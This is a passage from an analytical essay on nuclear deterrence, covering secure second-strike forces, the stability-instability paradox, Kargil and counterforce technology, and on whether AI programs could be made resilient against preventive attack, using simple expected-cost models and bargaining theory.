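Another objection is that leaders can be deterred from attacking without seeing a large, secure force. Bundy believed that leaders would recognize beforehand that any decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb onto one of their own cities would be a catastrophic blunder. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, uses American policy to support this view. He infers what governments want from what they do, as economists infer what people want from what they buy. The United States has installed about 1,400 radiation detectors at its own ports and paid for others at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union. It invaded Iraq partly because it feared that Iraq was seeking a nuclear weapon. Boyd concludes that a country able to explode a single bomb in an American city may be able to deter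 the United States.

He adds that destroying an enemy's missiles might not remove this danger. A government that survived a first strike could smuggle a bomb into the United States later, and would have little left to lose. Even a force that looks vulnerable may therefore deter an attack.

Some older evidence supports Boyd. According to an American estimate from the early 1950s, published by the Office of the Historian, even a Soviet attack on American atomic forces would probably not prevent a counterattack that the Soviet Union would find unacceptable. RAND worried about exposed bombers in the same years. Kennedy did not order a first strike in 1961, although the Soviet force was weak.

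Wohlstetter's defenders have two good replies. First, governments buy detectors in peacetime, when the alternative to a nuclear explosion is no explosion at all. Second, a leader who believes that hundreds of weapons are about to arrive may accept one or two to prevent the rest, which is the comparison the F/S rule describes. Boyd agrees that leaders may accept more risk to protect a vital interest, but he doubts that their attitudes toward a nuclear explosion could differ so widely.

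American weapons purchases are also ambiguous evidence. The government has spent heavily on accurate missiles, stealth bombers and systems for finding mobile launchers, all useful for attacking an enemy's nuclear forces. Boyd infers that leaders either fear nuclear terrorism less than they claim or own weapons they would never dare to use in a first strike, but the purchases alone cannot show which is true. Kaysen's study suggests that a few enemy weapons that might survive may be enough to stop a president from attacking, but not to stop his advisers from planning an attack.

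### Statistics on nuclear weapons and war

Statistics offer little help, because no nuclear state has launched a disarming nuclear attack on another. Researchers can study only wars and smaller clashes, and most have compared states with nuclear weapons to states without them. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Robert Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states over more than a century and found that war was much less likely if both had nuclear weapons, and more likely if only one did. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, 2015) used different methods and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars.

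There have been so few wars between nuclear states that small choices about method can change a study's result. Researchers often count only one, the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. These studies also compare states by whether they have nuclear weapons, not by whether those weapons could survive an attack.

A more direct test would compare the years before and after a state first sent missile submarines on patrol. But only a handful of states have done so, and by then they usually had larger arsenals and more experience with nuclear weapons. Their political relations and satellites were changing too. If they fought less often afterward, it would be hard to know how much of the decline was due to the submarines.

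### How much did it matter that rivals could see?

Kennedy's conclusion in 1963 depended on his belief that many Soviet weapons would reach the United States, but Soviet leaders had done little to show him that they would. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee used American intelligence estimates of the Soviet force. In its strongest test of a first strike, some of the retaliation came from missiles that American planners assumed existed but whose positions they did not know well enough to attack.

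Khrushchev's exaggerated missile claims provide a rough test of whether beliefs about a rival's strength matter apart from its actual strength. New intelligence estimates that contradicted his claims circulated in June and September 1961, and Kaysen sent his proposal on 5 September. The timing fits the idea that a first strike becomes more tempting when a rival's force looks weak, even if the force itself hasn't changed. But the Berlin crisis was also worsening in those months, which gave officials a separate reason to look for new options.

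The effect of deploying Polaris submarines is equally hard to separate from the effect of publicizing them, because the United States did both at almost the same time. The Soviet Union's secrecy about Perimeter is no better as a test. American leaders already knew about Soviet submarines and more than a thousand land-based missiles, so they had ample reason to expect retaliation even without Perimeter.

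## What happens when secure forces embolden their owners or stop being secure?

By late 1963 Kennedy believed that neither superpower could gain by striking first. Schelling wanted both sides to believe this, but other strategists had already noticed that a government that no longer fears a nuclear first strike may feel freer to start a smaller war. Its security may also be temporary, because its rival can keep working on ways to find and destroy its weapons.

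### Small wars under a nuclear stalemate

The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder discussed the same idea in a 1965 essay. Now called the stability-instability paradox, it holds that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable relations are at lower levels of violence. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon reread the essay for *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) and found that Snyder had described the idea as a point others often made, then added that "one could argue precisely the opposite." Most people who use the idea nevertheless credit Snyder with it.

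The paradox assumes that each side can retaliate after a first strike, so neither will choose an all-out nuclear war. It also assumes that the victim of a small attack will therefore not respond with nuclear weapons, and that the attacker knows this. Finally, the attacker must expect to do well in conventional fighting, since nuclear weapons will not affect the result.

Secure nuclear forces can make a government more or less willing to start a local war. Suppose it would gain 2 by seizing a border province, on a scale where it would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Even if it is sure to win the local fighting, the attack makes sense only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 2 percent. Secure forces may reduce that risk, because neither side has to fire its missiles before it loses them. But they also increase the losses in a nuclear war. If the rival's weapons were so exposed that the government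 would lose only 20, it could accept a risk of about 9 percent.

Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, explains why the paradox mainly worried the West during the Cold War. American officials thought the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, and threatened to respond to an invasion with nuclear weapons. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate against American cities, that threat became hard to believe. The United States therefore tried to make escalation more likely. It kept troops in Europe partly as a trip wire, along with short-range nuclear weapons that an invading army would have to attack or face. It also planned limited nuclear strikes and bought counterforce weapons, which could give a president a reason to strike first in a crisis.

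The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. Kapur thinks this suggests that the American measures worked, but there would also have been no invasion if Soviet leaders had never wanted one.

### The Kargil war

The 1999 war between India and Pakistan was a rare case for testing the paradox, because both countries had tested nuclear weapons a year earlier. Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometers deep along a 150-kilometer front near Kargil. Pakistan claimed the soldiers were irregular fighters. The war lasted about eight weeks and caused more than 1,000 battle deaths. India fought to recover the ground but did not send its forces across the line.

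Many scholars saw the war as an example of the paradox. Šumit Ganguly wrote that it closely fit the paradox, and Kenneth Waltz said that nuclear weapons "tempt countries to fight small wars." Kapur disagrees, because Pakistan, which attacked, was the weaker country. A few years after the war, India had about 1.17 million active troops to Pakistan's 550,000, and twice as many combat aircraft. Pakistan might have matched India for a few weeks, but after about six weeks India could have fielded roughly 28 divisions against 21. If Pakistani leaders had been sure that nobody would use nuclear weapons, they would have had to fear a crushing counterattack.

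In Kapur's account, Pakistan relied on the danger of nuclear war. A small incursion was unlikely to lead directly to nuclear use, but a full Indian invasion might have, so India had a reason to hold back. The danger also drew in foreign governments, which might have helped Pakistan get a better settlement over Kashmir than it could win alone. A lower risk of escalation would have made the attack less tempting, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts.

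This explains better than the paradox does why the weaker side attacked and the stronger side showed restraint. But Kargil is weak evidence of what governments do when both have secure forces, because India's and Pakistan's arsenals were small and new.

India has since become less restrained. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan's Punjab province, and the two countries exchanged strikes for four days. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling*, a study of conflicts that year, concludes that nuclear weapons now encourage states to use limited conventional force aggressively, and warns that this could lead to miscalculation.

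### The statistical dispute

Rauchhaus took the results of *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* as support for the paradox because they suggested that nuclear weapons prevented major wars but allowed more lower-level conflict.

Bell and Miller (2013) challenged both conclusions. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely than other pairs to fight a war, but Bell and Miller explained that a computational error had exaggerated this effect by a factor of several million. Nuclear states had other reasons to avoid war with each other, since many were far apart and even a conventional war between great powers would have been very destructive.

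They also did not find that pairs of nuclear states fought more at low levels, after accounting for how often each pair had fought before getting the weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had already fought three wars by 1971. Anyone who ignored this history could mistake the effects of a much older conflict for the effects of nuclear weapons.

Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict when only one state had nuclear weapons, probably because new nuclear states developed wider interests and got into disputes with countries they had not fought before. This is a kind of emboldening, but it doesn't depend on a nuclear stalemate, since the other country has no nuclear weapons. Later work has also disputed their results.

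Earlier studies may have counted the wrong kind of conflict. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found significantly more of it between nuclear-armed states. Cold War examples include Soviet aid to North Vietnam and American aid to the Afghan rebels. But states with powerful rivals and distant interests are more likely both to build nuclear weapons and to support other people's wars, so the effect of the weapons is hard to isolate.

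### Why the risk of escalation still restrains

The political scientist Robert Jervis stated the paradox in one sentence in 1984, but he did not think secure forces made lesser aggression safe. Neither side can be certain that a limited war will stay limited, even if neither would deliberately start a nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, described this view in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said Schelling and Jervis thought contests between nuclear states depended less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cared more and would accept more risk.

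The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can keep bidding even after it has lost on the battlefield.

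By this reasoning, secure forces may embolden a state to take a strip of mountain but not to march on its rival's capital, because the danger of escalation grows the more the defender cares about what it is losing. In the border example, an attack may seem worthwhile when it starts with a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, but not if the risk rises to 5 percent as the fighting spreads. This restraint disappears if both governments become convinced that nuclear war is impossible. Rusk saw that danger when Kennedy's advisers discussed the stalemate in 1963.

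### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

Schelling's argument also assumes that forces stay secure, and the history of submarines shows that keeping them secure takes continual work. Soviet missile submarines of the late 1960s were noisy, and their short-range missiles forced them to patrol near the American coasts. On the way they passed American microphones on the seabed, and American submarines sometimes followed them. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow, helped the Soviets learn how easily the Navy could find their submarines. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed missiles that could reach the United States from waters close to home, and it later built much quieter submarines.

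In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that American intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles was far better than most experts believed, during and after the Cold War. A Soviet planner who simply counted submarines could therefore have overestimated how many missiles would survive an American attack. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, went further in its review of the article, saying that a lack of intelligence was no longer an obstacle to a counterforce first strike.

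That conclusion is too strong, because finding many of an enemy's weapons is much easier than finding nearly all of them at once. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, and each attempt were independent, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survived.

Land-based mobile missiles have also been hard to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the missiles and the systems used to hunt them as evolving together, with each side responding to the other's progress.

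### The window of vulnerability

In the 1970s Americans began to worry about the safety of their land-based missiles. The Soviet Union was deploying 308 very large missiles, each able to carry up to ten warheads, while the United States had about 1,050 missiles in fixed silos. The Soviet Union could aim two warheads at every silo and have some left over. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, about 42 American missiles would survive.

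Paul Nitze and other critics of arms control warned that this would open a "window of vulnerability" until the United States had better weapons. They accepted that American submarines would survive, but argued that submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. A president who had lost the land-based missiles could still use the submarines against Soviet cities, but might give in instead, because the Soviet Union would have enough weapons left to destroy American cities in return.

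The warning relied heavily on calculations that nobody could test. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveys more than 40 models of American and Soviet attacks on each other's forces. Leitenberg argues that the practical constraints on an American counterforce attack would affect a Soviet one equally, so more American weapons would survive than the models suggested.

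Even if the arithmetic was right, a Soviet leader would have had to risk his country on his guess about how the president would respond. Nuclear explosions at a thousand silos would probably have killed millions of Americans through fallout, and roughly half of America's long-range warheads were on submarines. Exposed silos gave Washington a reason to launch its missiles on warning, before it could be sure an attack was real, even though they gave Moscow no good reason to start a war.

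A presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft largely ended the debate in 1983. It argued that planners should judge silos, bombers and submarines together, because the Soviet Union could not easily surprise all three at once. But it also recommended putting 100 new ten-warhead missiles, called MX, in existing silos. There they would be both useful in a first strike and vulnerable to one, which was a bad combination by the reasoning Wohlstetter had applied to Thor and Jupiter.

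### Better accuracy and better sensors

Accuracy matters more than explosive power against a silo. A bomb eight times as powerful destroys hard targets out to only about twice the distance, so halving the typical miss distance is as effective as multiplying the power by eight. If each warhead has a 50 percent chance of landing close enough to destroy a silo, halving the typical miss distance raises that chance to about 94 percent. With two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos, the expected number of surviving missiles falls from 50 to less than one.

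Lieber and Press (2017) argue that improvements in accuracy and remote sensing have made nuclear arsenals increasingly vulnerable. They question further arms reductions, because a smaller arsenal gives the attacker fewer targets to destroy. Schelling had made a similar point about treaty limits, but he could assume that about half of the attacking missiles would fail. Lieber and Press also recommend keeping several kinds of retaliatory weapons, in case a rival finds a way to defeat one of them.

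*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) similarly warns that computer analysis of data from sensors in many places could allow an enemy to detect submarines and mobile missiles reliably. Britain and France have kept fairly small arsenals because they expected enough of their weapons to survive and get through Moscow's missile defenses. If they could no longer expect this, they would have a reason to build more.

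### Why the superpowers kept trying to escape

Both superpowers kept buying weapons that could undermine mutual vulnerability, which is odd if it made them safer. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne (2017) used archives to study what American and Soviet leaders believed. She found that both countries had the technical basis for a durable stalemate by the early to mid-1960s, but neither government ever settled on the view that it would last. Each kept trying to escape the stalemate through new weapons or strategies.

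*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) gives examples of this hope of escaping vulnerability, such as Reagan's missile-defense program and the Soviet Union's elaborate civil defense. It also describes a reason to seek counterforce weapons that did not depend on this hope. The United States had promised to defend its allies even at the risk of nuclear war, and threatening to destroy both itself and the Soviet Union was not a convincing way to defend them. The British defense minister Denis Healey observed that it took only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans.

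The two weaknesses in Schelling's argument can therefore make each other worse. The United States wanted to discourage a Soviet invasion, which a nuclear stalemate might have made less risky for the Soviets, so it bought weapons that threatened Soviet missiles. Those weapons gave Soviet leaders more reason to fear a first strike and to build more missiles.

Milne saw a risk that the United States and China would repeat this pattern. Her calculations showed that the two countries were mutually vulnerable, but the United States might still be able to limit damage to itself under some conditions. Experts and former officials on both sides were unsure that the situation would last.

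China's buildup has since made that kind of attack harder. In December 2025 the Pentagon put China's stockpile for 2024 at a little over 600 warheads and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. China also has roughly 300 new silos, and aiming two warheads at each would take about 600, more than a third of the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy. But silos are the easiest targets for accurate warheads. This gives China a reason to prepare to launch on warning, and the Pentagon believes it is doing so.

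### Could AI make the ocean transparent?

A recent question in this debate is whether AI could find the weapons that are now hardest to find. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They suggest, but do not predict, that states might use it to create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, to locate every mobile launcher, or to build a missile defense that stops retaliation.

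The ocean makes submarines hard to find. Winter-Levy points out that it covers tens of millions of square miles and that seawater blocks nearly all radar and other electromagnetic signals. Searchers mostly have to listen, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the water distorts it. Commercial shipping is making the ocean noisier, and modern submarines are very quiet. Some have collided underwater because neither crew detected the other.

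AI could still help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and directing underwater drones to likely areas. But a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. An attacker would also need to find every submarine at the same moment, and Winter-Levy says a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. If submarines could no longer hide in the open ocean, countries could move them into large lakes, an idea Fearon credits to a colleague. An American submarine in Lake Superior would be out of reach of an enemy's antisubmarine forces, although it would have far less room to hide.

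Fearon mainly objects that nobody could rehearse the whole attack, which would require thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles and people against an enemy using decoys. If 1,000 steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, and one failure would spoil the attack, it would have a 37 percent chance of working. A real plan could survive some failures, but no AI system could reliably calculate how many, because it would have no data from a real attack.

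Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines. Analysts already have more satellite images than they can examine, and AI is good at recognizing patterns in them. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a system on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. The defender could respond with decoys, netting over roads and faster vehicles. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites, but that might look like the start of a war.

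Experts disagree about whether AI would help states more to find an enemy's retaliatory forces or to conceal their own. At a RAND workshop in 2017, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on AI-generated fakes, thought states would always be able to fool it. The RAND analyst Edward Geist has since argued that AI may do more for deception than for detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

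### Attacks on command networks and better missile defenses

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. In the Rodriguez interview, Winter-Levy and his coauthor Nikita Lalwani say a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to do this, because even orders from a bunker 700 meters underground travel over networks to reach the forces. But they add that an attacker could not test its malware on the real system beforehand.

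Fearon thinks governments can protect these networks by separating them more strictly from other computers and by using printed tables of random codes for messages. He adds that disabling communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored contact. Systems such as Perimeter make this harder, because they can order retaliation after normal communications fail. Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI system that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts this is realistic.

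Missile defense raises similar problems. In May 2025 President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole United States. Fearon argues that even a perfect missile shield would not prevent retaliation, because a rival could smuggle in small nuclear devices or use underwater drones. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because of concerns about American missile defenses, and said in October 2025 that it had tested the weapon.

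Defenses would not have to be perfect if a first strike had already destroyed most of the enemy's warheads. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo mutual deterrence. He writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could help a country find an enemy's weapons and stop some of those that survive. Suppose an attacker destroyed 97 percent of 1,000 enemy warheads and its defenses stopped 90 percent of the rest. Only three would get through. Fearon's case for doubting a perfect first strike or perfect defenses alone is weaker when applied to this combination. But the attacker would have to trust two untested systems, and three warheads could still destroy three cities.

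### When one side improves faster than the other can adapt

Most of these objections assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. A country that filled the ocean with sensors or built a large missile shield would give its rivals years of warning. But if a country used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collected, its rivals might not notice until too late. He expects governments to take time to test and adopt such tools even if the technology changes suddenly.

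A rival may also react to an advance that hasn't happened. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can cause instability if others merely believe it works, and that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that fully works. In terms of the F/S rule, a government that thinks a rival could soon find its submarines will raise its estimates of S, the damage from being struck first, and p, the chance of an attack. It may then disperse its forces, allow local commanders to fire without further orders, or prepare to launch on warning.

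Fearon doubts that confidence in AI would lead a government to plan a first strike in peacetime, because the gains would rarely justify the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He proposes making retaliatory forces more robust, which he thinks is possible even against much better AI. The United States might then have grounds to welcome quieter Chinese submarines, for the same reason that Schelling hoped the Soviets would have submarines the U.S. Navy could not find.

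## Would a visibly unstoppable AI program reduce the pressure to attack it?

A country can discourage a nuclear first strike by making its missiles hard to destroy, because the surviving missiles could be used to retaliate. It might similarly make an attack on its AI program futile by spreading the program over many data centers, keeping spare copies of its models, and letting rivals see that an attack would not stop it. But a surviving AI program does not punish the attacker, and protecting it does nothing to reduce the fear that made the rival consider an attack.

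### Submarines and data centers

A government would attack a missile submarine to prevent retaliation, and if the attack failed, the submarine could destroy the attacker's cities. It would attack an AI program to stop a rival from acquiring a capability the rival does not yet have. If that attack failed, the attacker would have wasted its effort and perhaps started a war, but the surviving data centers would not usually harm it. Retaliation would come from the victim's armed forces or cyber units, which could act whether or not the AI program survived. A program that already supplied its owner with powerful cyber weapons would be a partial exception.

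A state that leaves a rival's submarines alone avoids the harm they threaten, but one that leaves a rival's AI program alone may become weaker relative to that rival every year. Proof that an attack would fail gives the state a good reason not to attack, but it also means the state cannot prevent the development it fears.

The United States and the Soviet Union could both have submarines that would survive an attack, and Schelling hoped both would have them. But two countries may not both be able to win a race for AI. If the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals and keep that position, the other would lose. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubt that this will happen. They expect the major powers to reach the important milestones too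 close together for the first to remake the international order. Both sides could then have advanced AI, as both have submarines. But a government that expected this would already have much less reason to attack.

Outsiders can see only part of an AI program. Satellites can photograph data centers, but Sarah Kreps writes in her chapter that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because developers' real progress is in datasets, code and private computing clusters. Developers also have difficulty showing that a program is protected. They can copy a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and hide the copies. But a rival cannot check from orbit that the copies exist, and revealing their locations would help the rival destroy or steal them.

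An AI program's size is easier to demonstrate. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A rival can probably work that out for itself, but it still would not know how soon the program might become dangerous or what its owner would do with it.

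### When does a preventive attack pay?

The F/S rule covers only preemption, so a government considering a preventive attack needs a different comparison.

Suppose a rival expects that the completed program would cost it L in lost security, wealth or independence. An attack costs C, including any retaliation, and has a chance q of stopping the program. If the rival attacks, its expected cost is C + (1 − q)L, because the attack may fail. If it does nothing, and the threat is certain, its cost is L. Attacking is cheaper when

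qL > C.

The numbers in this section are illustrations, not estimates. Let L be 100 and C be 25. If q is 0.6, attacking leads to a loss of 25 + 40 = 65, which is better than accepting a loss of 100. If q is 0.2, attacking leads to a loss of 25 + 80 = 105, which is worse than accepting the loss of 100. The attack stops being worthwhile when q falls below 0.25.

Resilience, meaning the program's capacity to continue or recover after an attack, lowers q. It also makes success less valuable, because an attack that works may only delay the program. If the delay spared the rival a quarter of L, even an attack with a 60 percent chance of success would bring the rival an expected benefit of 15, less than the 25 it would lose by attacking.

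A threat of retaliation raises C instead. With q at 0.6, the program's owner could make an attack unattractive by raising C above 60, even if its data centers had no protection. The owner's nuclear and conventional forces may already do this for large attacks. Karl Mueller, who led the RAND study *Striking First*, makes this point in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, but adds that there must be some threshold below which an attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response.

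Small attacks are therefore the hardest to discourage, because an attack that costs almost nothing can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. If stopping the program is worth 100 to the attacker, a cyberattack that costs 1 and has a 5 percent chance of success has an expected benefit of 5. Ten independent attempts would cost 10 and have about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker may also expect to stay unidentified, in which case it will not factor in retaliation. A program that is plainly safe from missiles could therefore still face constant sabotage.

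Mueller replies that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. The history of cyberattacks partly supports him. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) reviews why publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He also asks how AI could change this, so past failures may be a poor guide to q.

### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

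War is destructive, so two governments should usually both prefer a settlement that reflects how a war would probably end. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell explained why they might fight anyway when power is about to shift. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong.

In a simple example, two states share something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The stronger one has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. The stronger state can expect 60 from fighting now, and the weaker one 20. Both would prefer a peaceful division of 65 and 35.

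Now suppose that by next year the stronger state's chance of winning will fall to 30 percent. It could then count on only about 27 of the remaining 90. Even if its rival gave it everything this year, it would have 37, less than the 60 it expects from war. The rival would promise it more in later years, but the stronger state has no reason to believe the promise. If its chance of winning instead fell only to 65 percent, it could expect about 58 next year, and a concession this year would be enough to keep the peace.

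The speed of AI progress therefore matters as well as the final result. If a rival expects to lose ground slowly, the two sides can adjust their bargain each year, but a sudden breakthrough would leave no time to do so. An unstoppable program lowers what the declining state can expect from fighting, so that state may reluctantly accept a bad future, even though the problem of broken promises remains.

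Powell assumed that power would shift whatever the two states did. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treated the shift as the result of a state's decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision, it can attack before the new weapons are ready, so a state that expects this will not start the buildup, and there will be no war. But if a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to try, and its rival may attack because of suspicions that turn out to be false. Debs and Monteiro applied this argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

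An AI program fits their account well, because companies and governments choose how much to build and outsiders cannot easily tell what they have achieved. Making the program unstoppable would make the threat of attack ineffective, when that threat might otherwise have persuaded its owner not to build it.

### The danger of announcing protection too early

Protecting an AI program takes time, and a rival may learn of the plan before the protection is in place. The rival then has a reason to attack while it still can.

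Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the program is a real threat, and the rival will find out next year. L is still 100 and C is 25. If the rival attacks now with q at 0.6, it loses 25 from the attack itself. The attack has a 40 percent chance of failing, so there is a 20 percent chance that the threat is real and the attack fails, which adds an expected loss of 20. The total expected loss is 45.

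If the rival waits and the program turns out to be harmless, the rival loses nothing. If the program is dangerous and q is still 0.6, the rival attacks next year, with an expected loss of 65. The expected loss from waiting is therefore half of 65, or 32.5. But if q will have fallen to 0.2 by then, an attack next year would be pointless and the rival would have to accept the loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is then 50.

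| Chance that an attack succeeds | Cost of attacking now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent now and next year | 45 | 32.5 | Wait |
| 60 percent now, 20 percent next year | 45 | 50 | Attack now |
| 20 percent now and next year | 65 | 50 | Wait |

A rival that would have waited for better information attacks now because it hears that the program will soon be safe from attack, even though the program has a 50 percent chance of being harmless. In this example, the announcement brings the attack forward whenever the rival expects q to be below 0.35 next year. If it expects q to fall to 0.2, the rival attacks now as long as it thinks the chance of a real threat is above about 42 percent.

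Once the protection works, it is useful to publicize it. Otherwise, a rival that wrongly believed q was still 0.6 would attack if it learned that the threat was real, and both countries would suffer from a futile attack. The safest course is to finish the protection first and then reveal it. This order is easier to follow with some measures than with others. A developer can copy its weights to several secure sites without outsiders noticing, but would have trouble hiding the construction of an underground data center. Secrecy is also risky, because a rival that discovers part of a hidden effort may assume that the rest is worse.

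Governments may have little time to think about these questions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants had to advise an American president after intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. A president in that position would have to judge whether the program was real, whether it could succeed and whether there would be a better chance to stop it later.

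### Would more openness help?

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend to do and may assume the worst. She suggests that rapid development could be safer than slow, murky development if governments can follow each other's progress. Published test results, the computing power in use and the electricity that data centers consume could all provide evidence of that progress without access to a developer's code.

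The example above partly supports her. The rival waits when q is stable because it expects to learn the truth next year. If it expected to learn nothing, it would attack, because its loss would be 45 from attacking and 50 from never attacking.

But if the rival learns that the program is dangerous while q is still 0.6, it will attack. Openness can prevent attacks on harmless programs, but it can't reassure a rival about a dangerous one.

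Speed is also a doubtful remedy. It shortens the period of uncertainty but makes the shift in power more sudden, and in Powell's account sudden shifts make a settlement difficult. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same collection, warns that a fast race encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps concedes that a country that opens its program may lose an advantage to one that does not.

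Vaynman and Volpe also argue that inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons, but that verifying what an AI model is for could expose military and commercial secrets. Inspectors might need to see the model's algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Governments are therefore more likely to let rivals see how large a program is than what it can do.

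### How likely is an attack?

The most detailed attempt to answer this comes from Burdette and Demelash, whose working paper RAND later issued as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They set out four variables, which Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes from the later version:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
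- how effective the possible preventive strategies are
- how much those strategies cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

The second and third variables correspond to q and C, and the other two together determine L. A large shift in power is frightening only if it favors a hostile country, which is one reason the United States does not consider attacking British laboratories. The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

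Burdette and Demelash used three scenarios to argue that war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The second claim fits the inequality. A state that already has AGI may have better weapons and intelligence than the country trying to catch up, so its q could be higher and its C lower. It would also have seen what AGI can do, so it would have less doubt about the threat. No state has had AGI, so their conclusions depend on political reasoning and comparisons with other technologies.

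If Burdette and Demelash are right, the program in greatest danger of attack would belong to a country close behind a leader with AGI, so that country should worry most about resilience. Discussions of preventive attack often imagine instead that China would attack the leading American program.

Others think an attack is much more likely. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the forecast of Hendrycks and colleagues. In that forecast, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, so they would attack its data centers with malware or even bomb its computing and energy infrastructure.

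Mazarr doubts that either government would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. AI progress has no obvious threshold at which to attack, and he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Even after it arrived, its owner would need years to turn many of the gains into real power, because somebody would still have to test discoveries and manufacture goods. If that is right, a rival has less to fear from any single advance and more time to respond.

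Mueller also reads most reports on Chinese official thinking as showing that officials don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. Chinese experts seem to treat the competition as gradual, and they care about applying AI as well as building the best models. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use, in which case attacking the American program would be counterproductive.

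All of this could change if leaders' beliefs changed, because L is the loss the rival expects. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. He admits that the American government has little control over this, since AI companies attract investment by making large claims. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing officials that AI will be extremely powerful may make preventive attacks more likely, but keeping them uninformed is hardly safe either.

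### Data centers as targets in 2026

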